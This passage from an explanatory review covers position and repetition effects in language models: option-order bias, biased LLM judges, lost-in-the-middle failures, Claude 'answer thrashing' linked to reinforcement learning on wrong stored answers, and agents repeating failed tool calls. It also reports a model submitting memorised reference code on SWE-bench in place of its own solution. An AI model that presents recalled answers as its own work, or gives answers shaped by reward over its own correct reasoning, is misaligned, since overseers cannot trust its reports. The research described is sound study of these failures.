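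Repeating one word many times produces the same mark. Suppose ten other tokens come before the run, and each attracts ten times as much attention as one copy of the word. With ten copies, the other tokens receive 91% of the attention, but with 1,000 copies only 9%. As the run grows, the first layer's output for the repeated word approaches its output for that word alone at the start of a text. The same neurons then turn the copies into false sinks. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this effect took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3.

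To test for causation, Yona and colleagues set the suspected neurons' outputs to zero. The oversized vectors shrank both at the first token and along the run of repeated words, so the same neurons contribute to both. The researchers then designed a narrower fix that leaves the first token alone and holds neuron activity at its ordinary level everywhere else. In sample outputs, this prevented the drift.

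The fix had little effect on scores on five standard benchmarks. Llama 2's scores changed by less than one point, but Llama 1's fell by 1.8 points on one benchmark and a Mistral model's fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on each of the five. The explanation is incomplete, because some words never triggered false sinks in Llama 2 and the other models' first layers work somewhat differently.

In this failure, the copying heads promote the same word that the instruction requires, but the model still stops writing it. In the overrides described in earlier sections, a habit outweighed the instruction.

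### Multiple-choice answers that change with the order

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the answer options changed models' accuracy by roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks (cited in *Bits or permutations?*, 2026). More recent models are much less sensitive to the order, but it can still affect them.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four small or inexpensive models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, and counted an answer as changed if the model did not choose the same content every time. They also measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct option.

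| Model | Correct in the original order | Answer changed with the order | Spread across positions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions, but its accuracy was about the same wherever the correct option appeared. The changes were therefore not due to a consistent preference for one letter.

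Shuffling the answer options on law-school admission questions affected stronger models less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), it changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the answers from leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25% to 30% of those from small models. Roughly as many answers became right as became wrong, which suggests instability more than a fixed preference for certain positions.

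*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a fixed preference by putting the correct option in the same position for every MMLU question, then repeating the test for the other three positions. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Answering directly | Directly, after five examples | Reasoning step by step | Step by step, after five examples |
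| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Written reasoning reduced the gap for most models. GPT-5.2 was an exception, and its gap was largest with both reasoning and examples. The results also depended on language. On a smaller set of translated questions, GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

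Position seems to matter most when a model has little else to go on. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers hid the questions in a legal test and showed models only the four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7% of the time. Moving the correct answer from first place to last raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 65%.

Those choice rates correspond to a difference of about 1.8 logits between the last and first positions. If position added the same amount when the model could read the question, it would decide between options with similar logits but not overturn a lead of three or four logits. Results on open models are consistent with this. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that reordering mostly moves the answer among the few options that a model already ranks highest, and that answers change more often as the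 number of options grows. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that the effect also compounds over a series of decisions, such as an agent might make.

### Judges that favour the first or second text

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two texts is better. The request implies that the order of the texts should not matter, and some developers explicitly tell the model to ignore it.

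Suppose a judge sees text A first and text B second, and answers "first", which is a vote for A. In a new conversation, the judge sees B first and A second. If it answers "second", it has chosen A again. If it answers "first", it has chosen B, contradicting its earlier verdict even though the texts are the same.

Now suppose the judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties. It chooses the same text both times for 70 pairs, answers "first" both times for 24, and answers "second" both times for 6. The inconsistency rate is the share of contradictory pairs:

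(24 + 6) / 100 = 30%

The net preference for a position is a separate measure from the inconsistency rate. The first text won once in each of the 70 consistent pairs and twice in each of 24 contradictory pairs, for a total of 118 wins in 200 comparisons, or 59%, which is 9 points above an even split. If the 30 contradictory pairs had split 15 to 15, the net preference would be zero, but the inconsistency rate would still be 30%.

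Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the net preference of 21 judges on answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests with human ratings. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Distance from an even split (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
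| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 |

Several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, were tested with their built-in reasoning switched off, so those judges might do better in normal use. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not have revealed a bias toward one position. Qwen3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, but one position won about 69% of its comparisons.

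Among the 16 judges tested for contradictions, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Rates are much higher on other material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges of replies containing advertisements averaged 31.4%, and the best had a rate of 24.4%, though these figures also count ties that changed after the swap.

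A judge's preference can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second text both times in 794 of those pairs and the first text both times in one. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one task will be the same on another.

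Many contradictory verdicts may do little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that they occur mostly between texts of nearly equal quality, where either verdict is defensible, and concluded that measures of position bias overstate the damage to rankings. But small differences can decide which text ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score texts against a list of criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased of these judges, balancing the order of the criteria changed the top-ranked response for 21% to 38% of prompts.

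### Questions and facts in the middle of a long prompt

The best-known position effect is "lost in the middle": models use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the one useful document was in the middle.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 20 documents, placing the useful one in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. These larger models therefore no longer have serious trouble looking up a fact among 20 documents.

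More demanding prompts still cause large drops in accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of other text. The other text was similar problems with solutions, similar problems without them, or unrelated prose. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Middle, with a copy at the end |
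| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% | 98% |

Three of the four newer models had no trouble when the surrounding problems came with solutions, but all four did worse when the problems came without them. Adding a copy of the target problem at the end restored their accuracy, which shows that the models could solve it.

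Position can't be the whole explanation, because the surrounding text mattered so much. When that text was unrelated prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better with the problem in the middle than at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A model faced with many unsolved problems may answer the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't fully separate this distraction from an effect of position. Each accuracy figure comes from only 50 problems, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

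### What corrects order effects, and what it costs

The most direct correction is to ask again in other orders and combine the answers. This doubles the number of runs needed to judge a pair. With four options, rotating them takes four runs and trying every order takes 24. In Hanna and Feng's tests, having the model write out its reasoning and taking a majority vote over rotations gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

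PriDe, a method that needs less computation, estimates how much the model favours each option letter by testing several option orders on a small sample of questions. It then removes that preference from the model's later answers. This corrects a consistent preference, but it can't help much when the answers change with the order without favouring any letter.

Balancing the order doesn't make a judge's underlying assessment correct. If its two verdicts on a pair conflict, averaging them produces a tie. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that balancing did not reliably bring scores closer to human ratings, and that shuffling the criteria at random was enough if closer agreement was the only goal.

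Another approach is to show the model one option at a time and ask for a score from 0 to 100. The order of the options then can't affect the scores, but the model can't compare the options either. When Hanna and Feng tried this on MMLU, an arbitrary rule had to break ties on 12.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's questions and 21.2% of Llama's. All four models did 12 to 23 points worse on questions with options such as "all of the above".

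Changing how attention works can avoid both the extra runs and the isolation. Set-Based Prompting (2024) alters the causal mask and position encodings so that the model processes the options as an unordered set. Hanna and Feng report that this guarantees the same answer whatever the order of the options, with little effect on accuracy. Users of most commercial models can't apply the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

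Developers can also train models to depend less on position. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), such training raised accuracy for documents in the middle of the prompt by up to 18 points in Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position improved in all 12 comparisons across six models, although in some cases accuracy still rose towards the end of the prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that continued pre-training on long texts also helped Hunyuan-A13B.

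Extended reasoning is simpler to apply, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as almost immune to position bias, but they tested only two DeepSeek models. Three of the four newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study had reasoning turned on and still did worse on problems placed in the middle of unsolved ones.

Removing attention sinks has not been shown to solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets each head reduce its own output, which cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the change also raised the score on a test with 128,000-token prompts from 31.7 to 58.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b instead has an extra slot for spare attention that belongs to no token, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering*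 (2026) reports that 34% to 48% of the model's attention goes there. Both designs give heads another way to stay inactive, but they keep the causal mask, and neither result measures whether answers still change when the options are reordered.

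## Models that write an answer they have just rejected

Most of the overrides described so far leave some doubt about what the model understood. A model that gives the stock solution to an altered riddle may have missed the alteration, and one that answers "EU" may have taken the earlier replies as a sign of what the user wanted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much clearer cases, in which the model works out the right answer, writes a different one, points out the mistake and then makes it again.

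The term "answer thrashing" for this behaviour comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capabilities report released with the model in February. Anthropic's staff noticed the behaviour while reviewing transcripts from the model's training. They had already seen it in the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5.

### A triangle with an area of 24

The published example is a geometry problem about a triangle with area S. The model's reasoning reaches the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, but the model writes 48, marks it as correct, and writes that the result is interesting. It then redoes the multiplication, gets 24, and confirms it, but gives 48 as its final answer.

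The model then goes back and forth between 24 and 48. It complains twice that it keeps writing 48 by accident, and in the next sentence gives 48 as the answer. It apologises, gives 48, objects, and gives 24, then protests in capitals that it has just typed 48 again. It suggests that a demon has possessed it, proposes to accept 48 and move on, and settles on 48. It then calls that a joke, gives 24, and immediately gives 48. At the end of its reasoning, it announces that the reply will contain 48 because its fingers are possessed. In the reply, it correctly derives S = 24 but gives the area as 48 on the next line.

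The model first writes the wrong number, 48, because it makes a mistake in the calculation. It then corrects that step, and the later errors occur only when it states the result.

The clearest overrides come before the final reply, where the model writes 48 while trying to correct that same mistake. The 48 in the final reply is a less clear case because the model's last stated plan was to write 48. The reply follows that plan, even though 48 contradicts the calculation.

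### Why a misunderstanding can't be the cause

In the middle of the 48 transcript, the model has already written the right answer, labelled the other one a mistake, and stated which of the two it should give. Models can fail to follow instructions because they misread them, read them correctly but inferred that the user wanted something else, or could not work out the answer, but none of these explanations fits here.

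The Hermes-4 trace in which the model settled on "USA" in its reasoning but answered "EU" is similar. But that model went wrong only once, at the end, so the trace doesn't show whether it would have recognised the error. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognises its error and still keeps making it.

Other agitated transcripts look similar but have a different cause. In one, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model was deciding which local host names its code should accept. In the published excerpts, it declares its choice final four times, swears, and keeps reopening the question. In another, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model had found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, to a probability problem. It changed its mind 30 times before committing to one, and at one point judged them about equally likely.

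In both cases, the model's reasoning has not settled on an answer. The model writes whichever answer its reasoning favours at that moment, so no habit has overridden a settled answer. In thrashing, the model writes a different answer from the one its reasoning favours. A reader can detect this only by following the reasoning step by step, not by looking for capitals or swearing.

### Evidence of a memorised answer

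Anthropic attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning on problems with wrong stored answers. In this training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for each attempt, and highly rewarded attempts become more likely. The stored answer to the triangle problem was wrong, so 48 earned more reward than 24. Training would then have strengthened the link between this problem and 48, regardless of the model's arithmetic. Anthropic reports that thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong stored answers.

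Two analyses of the model's internal activity during the transcript support this. The first is an attribution graph, which estimates which features contributed to a chosen token, directly or through other features. Features are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers have matched to a concept or an output. The graph for the answer "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model processed the problem statement.

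The second reading comes from an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. When the researchers applied the oracle to a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

In both readings, the number appears while the model is processing the problem, before any reasoning about it. That is good evidence that the model had memorised a wrong answer, but weaker evidence about the loop. The oracle's description is generated text and can be wrong, and the graph is an estimate. Anthropic reports no ablation of the "say 48" feature, so we don't know whether the model would have written 24 without it. Anthropic also doesn't report how much the feature contributed relative to everything else that raised the score of "48". These are internal readings of a single transcript, which puts them in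 the middle of the three grades of evidence described at the start.

We also can't tell how often a wrong label leads to thrashing, because we don't know how many wrongly labelled problems the model answered without thrashing, whichever number it gave.

### The same failure with variable names

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model offered only to selected partners, reported thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers. The model tries to write one name, writes another, notices, and fails again. A wrong answer key can't easily explain this, because a variable's name seldom determines the reward. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, and that memorised answers are one example.

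This makes thrashing look more like the frequency prior. A variable name that nearly always follows a certain stretch of code resembles "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Unlike models that thrash, the models in the sayings test had no chance to object to what they had written. However, Anthropic infers the wider explanation from the variety of cases and reports no attribution graph for any of the variable names.

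The same card has a less obvious example of recalled text displacing a model's own work. SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from public code, so the reference solutions can end up in training text. On one task, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then submitted code containing exactly the same helper functions as the reference solution. The recalled code was correct, so the model had no error to report. This kind of substitution could be more common than thrashing and much harder to notice.

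Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That is about 70% less often than in training Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Anthropic doesn't explain how it identified the cases. These figures are for training, where a model may attempt the same problem many times. The company saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects thrashing to be negligible in real use of Mythos Preview.

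Mythos Preview usually recovered, either completing its task or giving the correct output in the text meant for the user, so anyone who read only the final replies would miss most of the episodes. Occasionally the model gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items. It had apparently managed to avoid the wrong token but still couldn't write the right one. This is a failure but hardly an override, because the memorised sequence didn't determine the output.

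### Readings of emotion concepts

Anthropic's researchers also looked for internal representations of emotion in Opus 4.6 during these episodes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found one feature for panic and anxiety, one for frustration, and one for self-deprecating remarks about errors such as typing mistakes.

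None of the three is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, about 15 times the implied rate of thrashing, and often appeared in long reasoning that expressed no distress. The frustration feature was active in only some thrashing episodes. It also appeared when the model had not rejected any answer but was stuck on an integral because every method led back to I = I.

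In Mythos Preview, the representations of negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, averaged over 40 examples of thrashing. They stayed high during the loop and returned to normal when the model recovered. The representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

The readings may merely reflect the angry words on the page. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic notes that such representations respond to surface wording and context, although it also has evidence that they influence behaviour. A jump at the first wrong answer is harder to explain by wording if the complaints come only afterwards, but an average over 40 episodes can't establish the order in each one. If the jump comes first, it is some evidence that the model registers the error internally before writing about it, which would strengthen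 the case against misunderstanding as the explanation.

The readings don't identify what causes the model to write the wrong answer, because similar readings occur when a model fails at a task. The representation of "desperate" rose and stayed high while Mythos Preview was trying to prove an inequality that can't be proved, and it also built up during 847 attempts to use a broken tool. The readings also don't show whether the model experiences anything.

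In pre-release interviews, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing. One instance described the model's computation as "overridden by something external to its reasoning" and called this a plausible source of bad experience, if the model has experiences. The description matches Anthropic's account but isn't independent support for it, because the interviewers had shown some instances a draft of the system card. "External" is also misleading in one respect, because the memorised 48 and the arithmetic that gives 24 come from the same trained network.

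### Whether copying keeps the loop going

Each time the model writes 48, even in a complaint about writing 48, it adds another copy of the number to the text it is continuing. Contextual entrainment would make that number more probable, and an induction head could promote it after a phrase such as "the answer is", which 48 has followed before. In the published excerpts of the reasoning, 48 appears 13 times and 24 only five times. Copying the earlier wrong answer could therefore help sustain the loop, but this is a hypothesis, and neither of Anthropic's two accounts of thrashing tests it.

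Copying probably didn't start the loop. A copying head can only repeat a 48 that is already in the text, and the published excerpt doesn't show one in the problem. Unless the problem did contain one, the first 48 must have come from somewhere else, and the "say 48" feature is the obvious candidate.

Copying may not be needed to continue the loop either. Suppose, as an invented example, that memorisation gives 48 a constant lead of 2 logits over 24 whenever the model is about to state the result. The model then writes 48 in 88% of its attempts, and on average does so about seven times before it first writes 24, which is enough to produce a long transcript of failed attempts.

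If copying also contributes, the wrong answer's lead should grow with each repetition. At a quarter of a logit per new copy, eight wrong answers would raise the lead to 4 logits, and the chance of writing 24 on the next attempt would fall from 12% to about 2%. If memory alone favored 48 by a constant amount, that chance would not change. Mythos Preview's frequent recoveries suggest that any growth in the lead is limited or that something else offsets it. Copy-suppression heads might do this, and copies of 24 in the text would help the right answer just as copies of 48 help the wrong one.

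Measuring the length of the loops would not show whether copying makes them harder to escape. Some problems presumably have stronger memorised answers than others, and most long loops would come from those problems. Escape would therefore seem to get harder as a loop goes on, even without any copying.

A better test would be to take a transcript in the middle of a loop, change every 48 in the reasoning to 36, and let the model continue. If it went back to writing 48, memory would be enough to keep the loop going. If it started writing 36, copying would be contributing to the loop. Outside researchers can't combine this test with an ablation, because Anthropic doesn't release the Claude models' weights.

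Even a result of 36 would leave two possibilities. When a narrator has complained several times about making the same slip, the text is likely to contain the slip again, particularly if it reads like a joke, as the model's remarks about demons and possessed fingers do. The model might be continuing that pattern as a whole, much as the models in Camassa and Shiller's experiment continued a run of French translations. The feature for self-deprecating remarks about typing mistakes fits this explanation, but it would also be active if the model were recognising a real mistake.

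### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later reports on behaviour in training cover related behaviours but mostly give no separate rate for thrashing. The table shows the two thrashing estimates alongside the Opus 5 card's figures for that model and two earlier ones.

| Model | Behaviour in training | Share of transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | about 0.03% (implied) |
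| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | about 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten or more changes of answer | above 10% early in training |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ten or more changes of answer | never above 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | High expressed distress | 0.4% at its peak |
| Claude Opus 5 | High expressed distress | 0.2% at its peak |

The lower rows can't substitute for a thrashing rate. Ten changes of answer may mean that a model is undecided, as with 1/3 and 2/5, and distress has many causes. In one Opus 5 transcript, the model announces a final formula for a question with an image, then protests in capitals and writes that it needs to stop and decide. The published lines don't show whether this is thrashing or an ordinary change of mind.

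For Opus 4.8, both the repeated changes and the outbursts became less common by the end of training. Anthropic believes this was a real reduction, because nothing in the training penalised the model for expressing them. The trend since then is less clear, because neither of two remarks about later models gives a rate of thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports slightly less frequent distress than in other recent models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments that the welfare assessment in the card for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, contained few surprises.

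The most informative later case arose by accident, while Anthropic was developing a safeguard to stop Claude from helping others build frontier language models. The first version modified the model's capabilities while it ran. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5 that were "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model.

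Memorised sequences may therefore not be the only cause of such loops. The prototypes also come closest to an experiment on the mechanism, since the failures appeared after engineers changed the running model. But Anthropic doesn't describe what the prototypes changed or give an example, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 was writing answers it had just rejected or only failing repeatedly and noticing that it had failed.

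## Agents that repeat a tool call that has just failed

In answer thrashing, the model itself detects that it has written the wrong answer. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a calendar or a file system. It can also detect a mistake from the error message that a tool returns when a call fails.

The model writes each tool call as text. Software called the harness runs the call, adds the call and its result to the transcript, and prompts the model for the next step, until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit. After a failure, the transcript therefore contains the exact text of the failed call, followed by the error message. The model can use the error message to try something else, as designers expect, but its tendency to copy earlier text can also lead it to repeat the failed call.

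Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the combined effect in six small models and then separated the two influences.

### Corrective gain and its two parts

The measure compares how likely the model is to write the failed call before and after the harness records the failure:

G = log P(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log P(failed call | transcript with the call and its error)

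Gumaan calls G the corrective gain. If G is positive, recording the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as the designer intended. If G is negative, recording the failure makes the model more likely to repeat it.

A third transcript helps to explain the result. It contains the failed call followed by a neutral message, "Call recorded.", which doesn't indicate whether the call worked. The change then splits into two terms:

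−G = copying term + meaning term

The copying term is the change in log-probability when the harness adds the call with the neutral message. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral one. If a model makes good use of error messages, its meaning term should be well below zero.

In one test item, the agent has to look up a contact. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the failed call is `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which uses an argument name that the tool doesn't recognise. The log-probabilities below are invented, but they change by about as much as the six models' averages did.

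| Transcript | Failed call | Correct call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | −20 | −8 |
| With the failed call and "Call recorded." | −6 | not needed |
| With the failed call and its error | −3 | −4 |

The corrective gain is −20 − (−3) = −17 nats. The copying term is −6 − (−20) = 14 nats, and the meaning term is −3 − (−6) = 3 nats. The error message makes the problem slightly worse here, because the failed call is more likely after it than after the neutral message.

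A log-probability of −3 is only a 5% chance, since the model could write many other things, but the failed call is now 2.7 times as likely as the correct one.

### Results for six small models

The tests took place in a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan made the failed calls by adding set types of error to correct ones, such as leaving out a required argument, misspelling the tool's name or writing a date in the wrong format. Every model was therefore tested on the same kinds of mistake, regardless of the mistakes it would have made itself.

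| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before | After | Exact repeats, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
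| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The gain was negative for every model and on at least 90% of individual items. It averaged −17.4 nats, 83% of which came from the copying term.

The repeat probability is calculated over only four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, it rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The last column shows how often the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always chose the most probable token. This averaged 19% after the failure and 0% before it.

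These measures don't always match. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-largest negative gain but would not have repeated any call exactly. As with contextual entrainment, a large rise may not change the model's first choice, so the gain alone poorly predicts how often an agent will get stuck.

The meaning term was positive in all six models. Gumaan suggests this is because error messages often name the tool and the argument again. Five of the models were slightly more likely to repeat the call after an error than after a message reporting that it had succeeded, although in two of those five the difference was within the margin of error.

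In a second test, three models had to repair short Python programs using the interpreter's real output, and they did respond slightly to errors. In SmolLM2-360M, the error message lowered the log-probability of repeating the faulty program by 0.7 nats, but the copying term raised it by 71. These totals are larger than those for tool calls because whole programs are much longer. Per token, the corrective gain was close to −1 nat in both tests.

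The copying term comes from comparing prompts, so it doesn't show whether induction heads, the heads behind contextual entrainment or some other circuit is responsible.

### Does copying raise every similar call?

The correct call usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value, so copying should make both more likely. If it raised both probabilities equally, a negative gain would be little help in predicting what the agent does next.

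The correct call became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call rose by 17.4, so the correct call's lead over it shrank by about 13 nats. In the Dana Bergmann example, the correct call went from 12 nats ahead to 1 nat behind. The repeat probability is also evidence that the failed call gained more, because an equal rise for all four candidates would have left it unchanged.

Gumaan also tried recording the failure of a different wrong call. In the two models tested, this made the original failed call 13.7 nats less likely than when the transcript contained it. Most of the effect therefore depends on which call the harness records. The substitute and the original were both damaged versions of the same correct call, so they shared much of their wording. An unrelated call would probably have made a bigger difference.

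A more serious limitation is that none of the models would have written any of these failed calls as its first choice before the failure. An agent in real use fails on calls that it chose itself.

### When the mistake is the model's own

Gumaan (2026) tested both kinds of mistake in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, using moves in Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The eight models again had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

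When a mistake was artificial, recording the failed move made it more likely by an average of 1.38 nats per token. This effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite. When the mistake was one of the model's own three most likely moves, recording it made that move less likely by 1.34 nats per token.

How a failure changes a move's probability depends on how likely the move was beforehand. Moves that started below 1% probability were never the model's top choice before the failure, but 22% of them were afterwards. Among moves that started above 30%, the share that were the top choice fell from 91% to 38%. Writing a move into the transcript seems to pull its probability towards a middling level.

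Any change to the prompt would cause some of this levelling, because a new context weakens the link with the old probabilities. But the model's original preferences persisted much more when the harness described the failure without quoting the move, so the quoted text probably causes most of the levelling.

This changes how we should interpret the tool-calling results. The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 shows that a record can lead a small model to make a call it would not otherwise have made. But when the agent made the mistake itself, the same record may well reduce repetition without preventing it. Gumaan has not repeated this comparison with tool calls.

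The games study also traced the effect through the training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The base model already became more likely to repeat failed moves, as one would expect if the copying comes from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on this tendency, but preference training with DPO removed most of it. DPO also helped OLMo 3.1 resist contradictory conversation histories in Camassa and Shiller's experiment.

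### Four remedies

In two of the tool-calling models, shortening the error message or adding a hint about the right argument changed the log-probability of repeating the failed call by at most 0.3 nats. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised it by 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3 nats.

Gumaan compared four larger changes:

- **Describing the failure.** The harness replaces the call with a note such as "attempt 1 failed: find_contact, an argument name was not recognised". This removed 76% of the average negative gain. A bare "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well in the two models that tried both, so the benefit came from leaving out the call and not from the explanation.
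- **Blocking the failed string.** The software lets the model begin the same call but rules out the token that would complete it. Blocking the first token would also prevent a corrected call that starts the same way.
- **Adding an instruction.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed. This changed the log-probability of repetition by 0.07 nats in the wrong direction, which is within the margin of error. Gumaan compares this with bans that name a forbidden word, but this instruction doesn't quote the call. The only copy is the one in the transcript.
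- **Deleting the attempt.** The harness removes the call and its error, and the model tries again from the earlier transcript.

Qwen2.5-0.5B then worked freely on 24 office tasks, so the mistakes this time were its own. It had up to six steps per task and always chose the most probable token.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
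| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed string blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, only the larger differences are reliable. Blocking clearly reduced repetition, with or without the description. The description alone probably did too, but the margin of error for its effect just reaches zero. The instruction had no clear effect on repetition but raised the share of tasks solved by 17 percentage points, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this increase.

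None of the other remedies solved more tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where it should have called a tool, and changing the record of a failed call can't fix that. Blocking a failed call could also just lead the model to copy other text. In the task with the most repetition, the standard agent made the same faulty call five times. With that string blocked, it repeated the call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

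Blocking repeated calls also prevents useful retries. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should send the same request again.

### Deleting the attempt and the case for a clean restart

Deletion produced the most repetition because it restored the exact transcript that had led to the failure. The model always took the most probable token, so the same input produced the same call again. The 80% in the table is close to the highest possible value, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. If one call works and the next fails five times, four of the five failures are repeats.

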